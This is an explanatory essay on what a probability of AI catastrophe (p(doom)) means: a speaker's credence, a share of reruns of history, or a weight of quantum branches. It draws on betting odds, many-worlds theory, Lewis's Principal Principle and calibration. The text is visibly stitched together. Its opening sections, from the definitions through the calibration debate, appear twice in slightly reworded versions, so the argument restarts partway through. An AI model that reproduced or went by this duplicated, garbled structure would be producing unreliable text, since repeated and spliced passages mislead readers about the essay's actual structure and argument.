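# The probability of AI catastrophe as a share of reruns of history or of quantum branches

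## What the two readings say

People who build artificial intelligence, and people who worry about it, often estimate the probability that it will end in catastrophe, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed that it could. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

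It is not obvious what would make that sentence true. A flat prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2036 can be checked in 2036, but a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with either outcome. Everyone could be dead after the ten years even if the risk was 3%, or alive even if it was 60%.

People often supply the missing fact in one of two ways. In the first, Hubinger's figure means that if history ran again many times from that September evening, more than a tenth of the runs would end in extinction. In the second, it means that the world splits into a great many quantum branches, and extinction actually happens in more than a tenth of them. Most people who explain p(doom) say the number is a measure of the speaker's confidence, not a share of runs or branches.

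### What p(doom) covers

The "doom" in p(doom) has no agreed definition. According to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, some people count dystopias while others count only extinction, some count only what happens before a date such as 2040, and some exclude disasters in which people deliberately misuse AI. Hubinger's figure is for a narrow event, everyone dying within ten years. The 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025 was for things going "really, really badly", which could include much more. From here on, catastrophe means human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by AI, with a date given where it matters.

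The word "doom" also misleadingly suggests fate. AISafety.info specifies that p(doom) is the probability that a catastrophe happens, not the probability that one is inevitable.

For years, AI specialists discussed these estimates among themselves. A wide public first encountered them through Coxon's post, which drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The estimates vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Different definitions of doom explain some of the spread, but probably not most of it.

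### Credence and objective chance

The mathematics of probability doesn't settle what such a number is about. The usual axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that no probability is negative, that the whole range of possibilities has probability 1, and that when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) mentions that length, area and volume obey these rules when suitably scaled. The fraction of white balls in an urn and the opinions of a consistent person obey them too. Someone can therefore switch from one sense of "probability" to another partway through an argument without making an arithmetic error.

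A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, given what they know. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin you have tossed and slapped against your wrist but haven't looked at. It has already landed heads or tails, so "50% heads" describes only your ignorance of the result.

Betting odds can be used to measure credences. If your credence in an event is c, you should regard odds of (1 − c) to c against it as fair. For c = 0.2, those odds are 4 to 1. A $1 stake wins $4, so your expected gain is 0.2 × $4 − 0.8 × $1 = $0, and by your estimate neither side of the bet has an advantage. AISafety.info uses the same odds for a sports team with a 20% chance of winning, and points out that they make sense even if the two teams have never met. Hubinger's "more than 10%" corresponds to odds shorter than 9 to 1 against.

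An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be left to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out more generally that a bet on something nobody can verify will not reveal a person's probability for it. The pessimist could take the money now and repay it with interest if humanity survives, but then the price also depends on how much the pessimist wants money now. So betting odds can explain what a credence of 10% means, but they are a poor way to measure anyone's credence in extinction.

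Objective chance is a probability that belongs to the world and does not depend on what anyone knows. The standard example is radioactive decay. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, so about four of every ten thousand such atoms will decay in that time. A person who knows no physics might have a credence of one half that a given atom will decay within the year, but the chance would still be roughly 0.0004.

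### The readings as exact claims

Both readings require a starting state, meaning how the world is when the reruns begin or the branches start to spread. For Hubinger's figure, the natural choice is the evening of the post.

The rerun reading also needs a rule, because something has to differ between one rerun and the next or they might all come out the same. Call the rule a rerun protocol. It states what stays fixed, what varies, and how much weight each variation gets. The rerun share is then the proportion of reruns, under that protocol, in which the catastrophe occurs. The reading can now be put exactly:

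"The probability of catastrophe is x" means that catastrophe occurs in a fraction x of reruns that start from the given state and follow the given protocol.

Hubinger's figure means that, out of a thousand equally weighted reruns from September 2026, more than a hundred would end with everyone dead by September 2036. Nobody will ever carry out the reruns, so the claim is about what would happen if someone did. In casual talk, people almost never specify how the reruns would be run.

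The branch reading comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to a 1957 paper by the physicist Hugh Everett. Quantum theory describes a system by a quantum state, which generally contains a component for each possible result of an experiment. Textbook accounts add that all the components but one disappear on measurement, a step called collapse, which Everett left out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), every result then occurs, each in its own world, and this happens everywhere, not only in laboratories. A branch is one of these effectively separate histories, and at any moment it has a single past and many futures.

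If a detector sits beside one radium atom for a year, then on Everett's account there are afterwards branches in which it has clicked and branches in which it has not, with an observer in each who sees one definite result. Each group of branches counts according to its branch weight, which is the square of the size of its amplitude, a number given by the quantum state. The amplitude for a click has a size of about 0.02, which gives a weight of 0.0004. The amplitude for no click has a size of about 0.9998, which gives a weight of 0.9996. The weights sum to 1, as probabilities do.

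A low-weight world is no smaller in space than a high-weight one, and its inhabitants feel just as real. The Stanford entry calls a world's weight its "measure of existence" and says that nobody experiences their own. Weight still plays the role of probability in the theory, in that the weight of the click equals the chance textbook physics assigns to it. Defenders of many worlds disagree about whether weights should be called chances. They do not calculate the weights by counting branches, which may have no definite number.

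The second reading, then:

"The probability of catastrophe is x" means that the later branches containing the catastrophe together have a fraction x of the weight of the branch they all descend from.

The last clause matters because our branch is already a tiny part of the whole quantum state. The probability of catastrophe depends on how that branch's weight divides among its futures.

On the branch reading, Hubinger's ten percent would be a claim about what does happen. If many worlds is correct and the branch weight of extinction is above a tenth, people die in those branches and survive in the others. If many worlds is wrong, there are no such branches to weigh, and someone who believes in collapse would have to speak of the chance of a single outcome. Someone designing a rerun protocol may also vary whatever seems interesting, whereas in the branch reading the starting state and the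 laws of physics fix all the variation. Where a point applies equally to rerun share and branch weight, "share" (s) can stand for either.

### What speakers say they mean

AISafety.info states plainly that p(doom) is a credence. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% is expressing their own uncertainty, not reporting how often doom has happened in similar cases or what a formal model yields. The number may change with whatever they have been thinking about lately, even when they have learned nothing new.

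The harshest critics of these numbers also read them as credences. Jake Gold, a software engineer who replied to Hubinger within a week, describes such figures in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) as "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment", and wants researchers to stop publishing them for that reason. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls them "feelings dressed up as numbers". Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. The two sides disagree about how much a credence is worth when so little evidence supports it, but hardly anyone on either side maintains that Hubinger was reporting a share.

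Even so, a stated figure can be unclear. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. If asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, based on the faces you have seen. If asked how sure the evidence entitles you to be of a star, you might say 1/6, since you know of only one. If asked how plausible a star is, you might say 4/6, because all three hidden faces could have one. Calling each of these a "probability" can confuse them. Whichever answer you gave, the share of stars over many rolls would be about 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on the hidden faces.

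Lohn argues that with AI, ignorance matters far more than randomness. He cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.001. Each figure, read as a credence, can be consistent with everything else its holders believe, but at least one must be wrong if both give the share of reruns or branches that end in catastrophe, from the same starting state and under the same protocol.

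### Why people still want a share

An AI catastrophe can happen at most once and has not happened yet, so anyone who wants a probability to be a frequency has nothing to count. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes the contrast that bothers people. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the probability of drawing white is 40%, and a doubter can check by drawing a hundred balls. For human extinction, there is no such set of cases to sample. Reruns of history provide an imaginary set, and quantum branches provide a real one if Everett was right, though nobody can draw from it more than once.

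Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises the same worry as an objection to p(doom). In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone with the records could check his calculation, whereas a credence only has to be consistent with the speaker's other credences. The essay concludes that p(doom) cannot be wrong about the world and so is not informative about it. Reading p(doom) as a share of reruns or branches would answer this objection, at least in principle, because there would be a correct value and the speaker's number could differ from it.

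Alexander instead answers that good forecasters are calibrated, meaning that about 17% of the things they give a 17% chance actually happen. That is a real frequency, and it can be checked without any reruns. But it is measured across many different questions, so it is evidence of the forecaster's reliability and not of the accuracy of any single figure. Calibration on elections and impeachments also has to carry over to an event unlike anything on the forecaster's record, and the critics see no evidence that it does. For very small risks, a record may reveal nothing. AI as Normal Technology compares a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for rounding every probability below 1% up to 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the perfect forecaster ahead. I think these objections do less damage to Alexander's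 case for using such numbers than to any hope of checking them.

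## What the two readings say

People who build artificial intelligence, and people who worry about it, often estimate the probability that it will end in catastrophe, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

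It is not obvious what would make that sentence true. A prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2036 will turn out true or false in 2036, but a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with either outcome. If everyone is dead by then, the risk might still have been 3% and humanity unlucky, and if everyone is alive, the risk might have been 60%.

People often supply the missing fact in one of two ways. On the first reading, Hubinger's figure means that if history were rerun many times from that September evening, more than a tenth of the runs would end in extinction. On the second, it means that quantum physics splits the world into a great many branches and extinction actually happens in more than a tenth of them. Both readings treat the probability as a share of something, whereas p(doom) is usually explained as how confident the speaker is.

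### What p(doom) covers

The "doom" in p(doom) has no agreed definition. According to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, some people count dystopias while others count only extinction, some count only what happens before a date such as 2040, and some leave out disasters in which people misuse AI. Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% in 2025 for things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which could include many more outcomes. From here on, catastrophe means human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by AI, with a date attached where one matters.

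The word "doom" also misleadingly suggests fate. AISafety.info says that p(doom) is the probability that a catastrophe happens, not the probability that one is inevitable.

For years, estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe were discussed mainly by people in the field. Then Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views and introduced them to a wide public. The estimates vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Different definitions of doom explain some of the spread, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

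### Credence and objective chance

The mathematics of probability doesn't determine what such a number refers to. The usual axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that no probability is negative, that all the possibilities together have probability 1, and that when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) mentions that length, area and volume, suitably scaled, obey these rules. The fraction of white balls in an urn obeys them too, and so do a consistent person's degrees of belief. Someone can therefore switch from one sense of "probability" to another partway through an argument without making an arithmetic error.

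A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, given what they know. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin you have flipped and slapped against your wrist. It has already landed heads or tails, so "50% heads" describes only your ignorance of the result.

Credences can be measured by betting odds. If your credence in an event is c, the odds against it that you should regard as fair are (1 − c) to c. For c = 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1, so you stake $1 to win $4. Your expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so by your own estimate neither side of the bet has an advantage. AISafety.info uses the same odds for a sports team with a 20% chance of winning, and points out that they make sense even if the two teams have never met. Hubinger's "more than 10%" corresponds to odds shorter than 9 to 1 against.

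An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be left to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out more generally that a bet on something nobody can verify will not reveal a person's probability for it. The pessimist could take the money now and repay it with interest if the world is still here, but then the terms would also depend on how much the pessimist wants money now. Betting odds are therefore useful for explaining what a credence of 10% means, but they are a poor way to measure anyone's credence in extinction.

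Objective chance is a probability that is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The standard example is radioactive decay. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, so about four of every ten thousand such atoms will decay in that time. A person who knows no physics might have a credence of one half that a given atom will decay within the year, but the chance would still be roughly 0.0004.

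### The readings as exact claims

In both readings, the reruns or branches must start from the state of the world at a particular moment. For Hubinger's figure, the natural choice is the evening of the post.

The rerun reading also needs a rule, because something has to differ between one rerun and the next or they might all come out the same. Call the rule a rerun protocol. It fixes what stays the same, what varies, and how much weight each variation gets. The rerun share is the proportion of reruns, under that protocol, in which the catastrophe occurs. The exact claim is then:

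"The probability of catastrophe is x" means that a share x of reruns from the given starting state, under the given protocol, end in catastrophe.

Hubinger's figure implies that if history were rerun a thousand times from September 2026, with every rerun weighted equally, everyone would be dead by September 2036 in more than a hundred of them. The claim is hypothetical, since nobody will ever carry out the reruns, and in casual talk people rarely specify how they would be set up.

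The branch reading comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett introduced in a 1957 paper. Quantum theory describes a system by a quantum state, which contains a component for each possible result of an experiment. Textbook accounts add that measurement makes all but one of the components disappear, which physicists call collapse. Everett left out collapse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), every result then occurs, each in its own world, and this happens everywhere, not only in laboratories. A branch is one of these effectively separate histories. At any moment, it has one past and many futures.

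If a detector sits beside one radium atom for a year, then on Everett's account it has clicked in some branches and not in others, and observers in each branch see one definite result. The quantum state gives each of these two groups of branches a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the group's branch weight. The amplitude for a click has a size of about 0.02, which gives a weight of 0.0004. The amplitude for no click has a size of about 0.9998, which gives a weight of 0.9996. The weights sum to 1, as probabilities do.

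A low-weight world is as large as a high-weight one, and its inhabitants feel just as real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls a world's weight its "measure of existence" and adds that nobody directly experiences their own. The theory uses weight as probability, and the weight of the click equals the chance that textbook physics assigns to it. Defenders of many worlds disagree about whether the weights should be called chances. They do not calculate the weights by counting branches, which may have no definite number.

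The second reading, then:

"The probability of catastrophe is x" means that the later branches containing the catastrophe together have a fraction x of the weight of the branch they all descend from.

The last clause matters because our own branch is already a tiny part of the whole quantum state. The probability depends on how that branch's weight divides among its futures.

On the branch reading, Hubinger's ten percent would be a claim about what actually happens. If many worlds is correct and the branch weight of extinction is above a tenth, people die in those branches and, unless the weight is 1, survive in others. If many worlds is wrong, there are no such branches to weigh, and someone who believes in wavefunction collapse would have to speak of the chance of a single outcome. The rerun reading also lets whoever designs the protocol vary whatever seems interesting, whereas in the branch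 reading the starting state and the laws of physics fix all the variation. Where a point applies equally to rerun share and branch weight, "share" (s) can stand for either.

### What speakers say they mean

AISafety.info describes p(doom) as a credence. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% is expressing their own uncertainty, not claiming that doom has happened in 20% of some class of similar cases or that a formal model yields that figure. The number may drift with whatever they happen to be thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new.

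Harsh critics of these numbers accept this description. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, replied to Hubinger within a week, calling such figures "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment" and asking AI company staff to stop publishing them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses the phrase "feelings dressed up as numbers". Hinton, whose own figure is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. These critics question how much a credence is worth when so little evidence supports it, but none of them supposes that Hubinger measured a share.

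Even so, a stated figure can be unclear. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three faces in view, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the faces you can see. If asked how sure the evidence entitles you to be, you might say 1/6, because you know of only one star. If asked how plausible a star is, you might say 4/6, because all three hidden faces could also have stars. A single "probability" can fail to distinguish these answers. Whichever you give, the share of stars over many rolls will be about 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many hidden faces have stars.

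Lohn argues that with AI, ignorance matters far more than randomness. The same brief cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.001. If these figures are credences, each can be consistent with everything else its group believes, but at most one can be correct if both estimate the share of reruns or branches that end in catastrophe, given the same starting state and protocol.

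### Why people still want a share

An AI catastrophe can happen at most once and has not happened yet, so there are no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts such events with drawing balls from an urn. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the probability of drawing white is 40%, and a doubter can check by drawing a hundred balls. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way. Reruns of history are only an imaginary set of cases in which to count catastrophes. Quantum branches are real if Everett was right, but nobody can sample them.

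Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that p(doom) cannot be wrong about the world, and so carries no information about it, because a credence only has to fit with the speaker's other credences. By contrast, when the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, anyone with the records could check the figure. Reading p(doom) as a share of reruns or branches would answer the objection, at least in principle, because the share would have a correct value that the speaker could get wrong.

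Alexander instead appeals to the calibration of good forecasters. Of all the things to which they give a 17% chance, about 17% happen. This is a real frequency, so their numbers can be checked without any reruns. But it covers many different questions, so it tests the forecaster rather than any single figure. The critics also see no evidence that calibration on elections and impeachments carries over to an event unlike anything on the forecaster's record. For very small risks, a record may be no use at all. AI as Normal Technology compares a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for rounding every probability below 1% up to 1%. On one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that the perfect forecaster scores better.

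Listeners outside the field still interpret p(doom) as a share of cases. Axios compares it to a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People are used to hearing aircraft risk expressed as accidents per number of flights, so it is natural to hear Hubinger's figure the same way.

The field's everyday wording encourages the branch reading. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, talk of "the worlds where alignment is easy" when they mean the possibility that it is. In a thread titled *what to read on the informal multi world model*, one contributor warned against treating those worlds as Everett branches, since AI might kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present. People do make this mistake, for instance when they infer that a 99% risk guarantees survivors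 in 1% of worlds.

Whether a share is well defined and whether speakers mean it are separate questions. The share of stars on Lohn's die is definite even if the person guessing has never thought about it. Someone may also mean a share of reruns when nobody has said what varies between them, and then there may be no particular number for them to be right about. Neither answer settles whether the share matters for what anyone should do. The same LessWrong contributor thought there was a decent chance that people very like us will survive in branches that split from ours centuries ago, and wrote that this "does not significantly reduce my sadness" about what may happen in this one. Someone who did take comfort from it would have a reason to care about branch weights, even if every p(doom) they had given was a credence.

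## Why a credence is not a share

A LessWrong contributor warned that AI might kill everyone in every future branch. A second contributor replied that this would require a probability of annihilation of exactly 100%, since a 99% risk guarantees survivors in 1% of worlds. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, gives a lower estimate than 100%. The first contributor answered that this argument treats all our uncertainty as uncertainty about which branch we will end up in. Some of it is about deterministic processes already under way whose results we can't predict.

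The reply listed three possibilities: AI kills everyone in every future branch, humanity survives in every future branch, or the outcome depends on the branch. Someone who is unsure can split their belief among these in many ways and still reach 99%.

| Belief about the future branches | Credence in catastrophe | Credence that any branch has survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that catastrophe has 99% of the weight | 0.99 | 1 |
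| 90% sure that it has all the weight; otherwise it has 90% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 99% sure that it has all the weight; otherwise it has none | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 | 0.01 |

Only someone with the beliefs in the top row can be sure of survivors. The second contributor's defence was that talk of Everett branches is talk of objective probability. If the 99% is a branch weight, the other 1% of branches have survivors by definition. But another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky's figure is a credence, which is a different quantity from a branch weight.

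A 99% credence in catastrophe limits what someone can believe about the branches. The total weight of the surviving branches, averaged over everything they think possible, must be 1%. So they can be at most 10% confident that surviving branches have a tenth of the weight or more, because higher confidence would push the average above 1%. But they can be 99% sure that no branch survives.

Someone else in the thread objected that "every branch" is extremely demanding. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a given bit of a computer's memory with probability 10⁻¹², and an error-corrected calculation fails only if 200 such flips coincide. The probability of failure is then 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. Nobody will ever see this happen, but it does happen in some branches if many worlds is correct. By the same reasoning, a few branches almost certainly contain human survivors, however bad the prospects are. This seems right,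 but it doesn't support the inference that branches with survivors have 1% of the weight. It is more useful to read "every branch" as "all but a negligible part of the weight".

### Settled but unknown facts

Suppose a program takes ten minutes to run and should return 63, but a programmer's mistake means it will return 62. While it runs, you might reasonably be 90% confident of getting the right answer, even though you get the wrong one in practically every branch that descends from the start of the run. Whether the program returns the right answer is a settled but unknown fact, meaning that it is already true or false in every rerun or branch, but we don't know which. A digit of pi that nobody has looked up is another example. The difficulty of alignment could also be one, at least in part. If a training method reliably produces AI systems that turn against people, it may do so in practically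 every branch where a company relies on it.

*Quantum Immortality*, an essay prompted by pessimism about AI, has an example that mixes a settled fact with quantum chance. You guess the tenth digit of pi and go to sleep. Someone then flips seven quantum coins and kills you in your sleep unless your guess was right or all seven coins land heads. Your credence in surviving should be 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128, or about 0.107. But the share of branches in which you survive, by weight, is 1 if your guess was right and 1/128, or about 0.008, if it was wrong, so neither possible share is close to your credence.

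Including branches that split from ours long ago might bring the share close to a credence for some questions, but not for mathematical ones. An asteroid already heading for Earth will hit it in nearly all the branches that descend from today, so the share is close to 1 even if no astronomer has noticed the asteroid. Branches that split from ours long ago may contain people whose experiences are just like ours but whose asteroids are in different places. Across that larger set, the asteroid strikes in only a small part of the weight, perhaps similar to an astronomer's credence in an impact before anyone spots it. However, this share is no longer measured from the present branch. The digits of pi are the same in all branches, no matter when they split, so including more branches can't turn a credence about a digit into a share. If part of the difficulty of alignment is mathematical, it won't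 vary between branches either.

At the other extreme, nothing relevant is settled in advance. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* describes a hypothetical person who is certain that humanity's survival depends entirely on the random numbers with which one AI model starts its training, and that only 1% of draws lead to survival. If each rerun draws new numbers, catastrophe occurs in 99% of reruns. Anyone who knows the set-up should also have a 99% credence in catastrophe, so the second contributor's inference would be correct in this case.

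The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in what a person would learn from surviving. Survivors of a random draw learn only that they were lucky, but if survival depended on a settled fact, they learn something about that fact and whatever is connected with it. In the same essay's example, a person is unsure whether animals have as much moral weight as humans and whether humans can build machines as smart as themselves. Both questions may depend on whether humans are special in some way. Humanity is more likely to survive if such machines are impossible, so survival is evidence that humans are special. With the essay's numbers, supposing that humanity survives lowers the person's credence in equal moral weight for animals from 59% to 34%.

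### Credence as an average of shares

A credence is not a share, but it should often be an average of the shares that a person thinks possible. Suppose you would adopt the share as your own credence if you knew what it was. Write E[s] for the expected share, which you get by multiplying each possible share by your credence in it and adding up the results. If your beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, then your credence in catastrophe is

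c = E[s].

Someone can have a p(doom) of 50% and be certain that the share of reruns ending in catastrophe is not 50%. Suppose they think alignment is equally likely to be hard, in which case catastrophe occurs in 90% of reruns (s = 0.9), or easy, in which case it occurs in 10% (s = 0.1). Their credence that alignment is hard and catastrophe happens is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Their credence that alignment is easy and catastrophe happens is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Their total credence in catastrophe is therefore c = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

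The average has to be the arithmetic mean. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a post about uncertainty in AI forecasts, imagines flipping a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to flip next. One biased coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The arithmetic mean gives a 50% probability of heads on the second flip. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.99 × 0.01, gives 9.9%. It also gives 9.9% for tails, so the two probabilities do not add up to 1.

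All this assumes that you would adopt the share if you knew it. For objective chances, the usual justification is the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). It can be written as

C(A | X and E) = x.

Here A is an event, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any other evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at that time. C is any reasonable initial credence function, roughly the beliefs of a sensible person before seeing any evidence. If all you know about a radium atom is that its chance of decaying this year is 0.0004, then your credence that it will decay this year should be 0.0004. Lewis offered the principle as a statement of what people already take for granted about chance, and didn't derive it from anything more basic.

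One limit of the principle is that it applies only when your evidence is admissible, which roughly means that the evidence bears on the event only by bearing on its chance. Facts about the past are usually admissible, but a reliable report from the future is not. If a trustworthy time traveller told you that the atom will decay in June, you should believe it, even though the chance today is still 0.0004.

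Lewis also found that the principle conflicts with his own theory of chance, in which the chances depend on everything that happens, including future events. That theory can give a small chance to a future so odd that, if it happened, the chances would have been different all along. Anyone who knows the actual chances can rule that future out, yet the principle requires them to give it a positive credence. In 1994 Lewis, Ned Hall and Michael Thau published repairs, which leave credences almost unchanged in ordinary cases.

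A more serious limit for reruns is that Lewis's principle is about chances, and a rerun share need not be a chance. Suppose a protocol replaces the staff of every AI company with people picked at random. You know who actually works there, so you would have little reason to adopt the share of those reruns that end in catastrophe as your credence. Adopting a rerun share makes sense only if you know nothing about the actual history that bears on the outcome beyond what the protocol holds fixed. Defenders of many worlds argue that branch weights should guide credence as chances do, but that is a separate dispute. Even where the principle applies, it doesn't determine how to divide belief between 0.9 and 0.1.

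Because c depends only on the average, it can stay the same while the possible shares change. Suppose humanity dies if a certain digit of pi, which nobody has computed, is odd. Your credence in catastrophe is 0.5, and the share is either 0 or 1. Now suppose a quantum coin picks which of two such digits decides. The share is 0 if both digits are even (credence 0.25), 1 if both are odd (0.25) and 0.5 if they differ (0.5). Your credence in catastrophe is still 0.5, but your credence that some branches contain survivors has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. A comment on *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* makes the general point that adding branches can't lower the overall subjective chance of catastrophe, though it can make it more likely that at least a few branches survive.

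### One bet and two reruns

Nobody can tell from a single bet whether a person who says 50% knows that the share is 0.5 or thinks 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely. If a bet pays you an amount a in the event of catastrophe and an amount b otherwise, and you could collect in either case, you should value it at c × a + (1 − c) × b, where c is your credence in catastrophe. Your beliefs about the share affect this value only through c, which is the average of the possible shares, weighted by how likely you think each one is. So two people with the same credence will accept the same bets on one run of history, whatever they believe about the share.

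With two reruns, the difference appears. If the reruns are independent once the share is given, catastrophe occurs in both with probability s². The person who is split between 0.9 and 0.1 should therefore have a credence of

E[s²] = 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41

that both end in catastrophe. Squaring the credence in a single catastrophe would give only 0.25.

| Belief about the share | Catastrophe in one rerun | In both of two | In exactly one of two | In neither |
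|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Evenly split between 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Evenly split between 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The gap between 0.41 and 0.25 is the variance of the share, which is the average squared distance between s and c. Here s is always 0.4 away from c, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. In general, E[s²] = c² + Var(s), so the more uncertain someone is about the share, the more they should expect the two reruns to match.

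Updating on the first rerun gives the same result. If it ends in catastrophe, the credence that alignment is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The credence in a second catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the probability that both reruns end in catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. A person who already knew that the share was 0.5 would learn nothing from the first rerun, and their credence in a second catastrophe would stay at 0.5.

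We can't observe a second rerun of history, although similar arithmetic applies when people face the same risk more than once. A more practical way to find out what a forecaster means by 50% is to ask how the estimate would change if they learned that alignment is hard. If it would rise to 90%, their estimate depends heavily on whether alignment is hard, which the 50% alone doesn't show.

### Whether the share is the number a credence estimates

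In one sense, it is correct to call s the true probability and c an estimate of it, because E[s] is the guess at the share with the smallest expected squared error. But in the example that guess is 0.5, which is certain to miss by 0.4.

A forecast's accuracy ultimately depends on the outcome, not the share. A forecast can be scored by its squared distance from the outcome, counting catastrophe as 1 and survival as 0, with lower scores better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the share is either 0.9 or 0.1, a forecaster who knew it would forecast that number and expect to score 0.09. One who knew the outcome would score 0. Learning the share would therefore remove 0.16 of the expected error, which is the variance of the share again, and leave 0.09. In this respect the share is more like the opinion of a much better informed forecaster than like the truth.

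*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay in the LessWrong tradition, argues that evidence can't lead people to the share of reruns or branches that end in AI catastrophe, at least for now. A probability is canonical, in the essay's sense, if it is "stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence". The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, even if no one has observed an impact like it, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and each new observation narrows the answer. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself.

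The argument uses Bayes' rule, which says that the odds between two theories after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one theory than under the other. If a theory that AI is very dangerous and a theory that it is fairly safe both predict everything seen so far equally well, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay the same. For instance, both theories predicted another year without a catastrophe. The essay calls this evidential screening.

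p(doom) then depends on the starting odds. The essay compares each framework to a programming language and halves a theory's initial credence for each extra bit needed to describe it in that language. Suppose that "alignment is hard" is ten bits shorter than "alignment is easy" in one person's language and ten bits longer in another's. The first person starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 that alignment is hard, and the second starts with the same odds that it is easy. If the shares are still 0.9 and 0.1, the first person's p(doom) is about 0.899 and the second's is about 0.101, and evidence that both theories predict equally well will not bring them closer. The gap has a limit, which depends on the length of the program needed to translate one language into the other.

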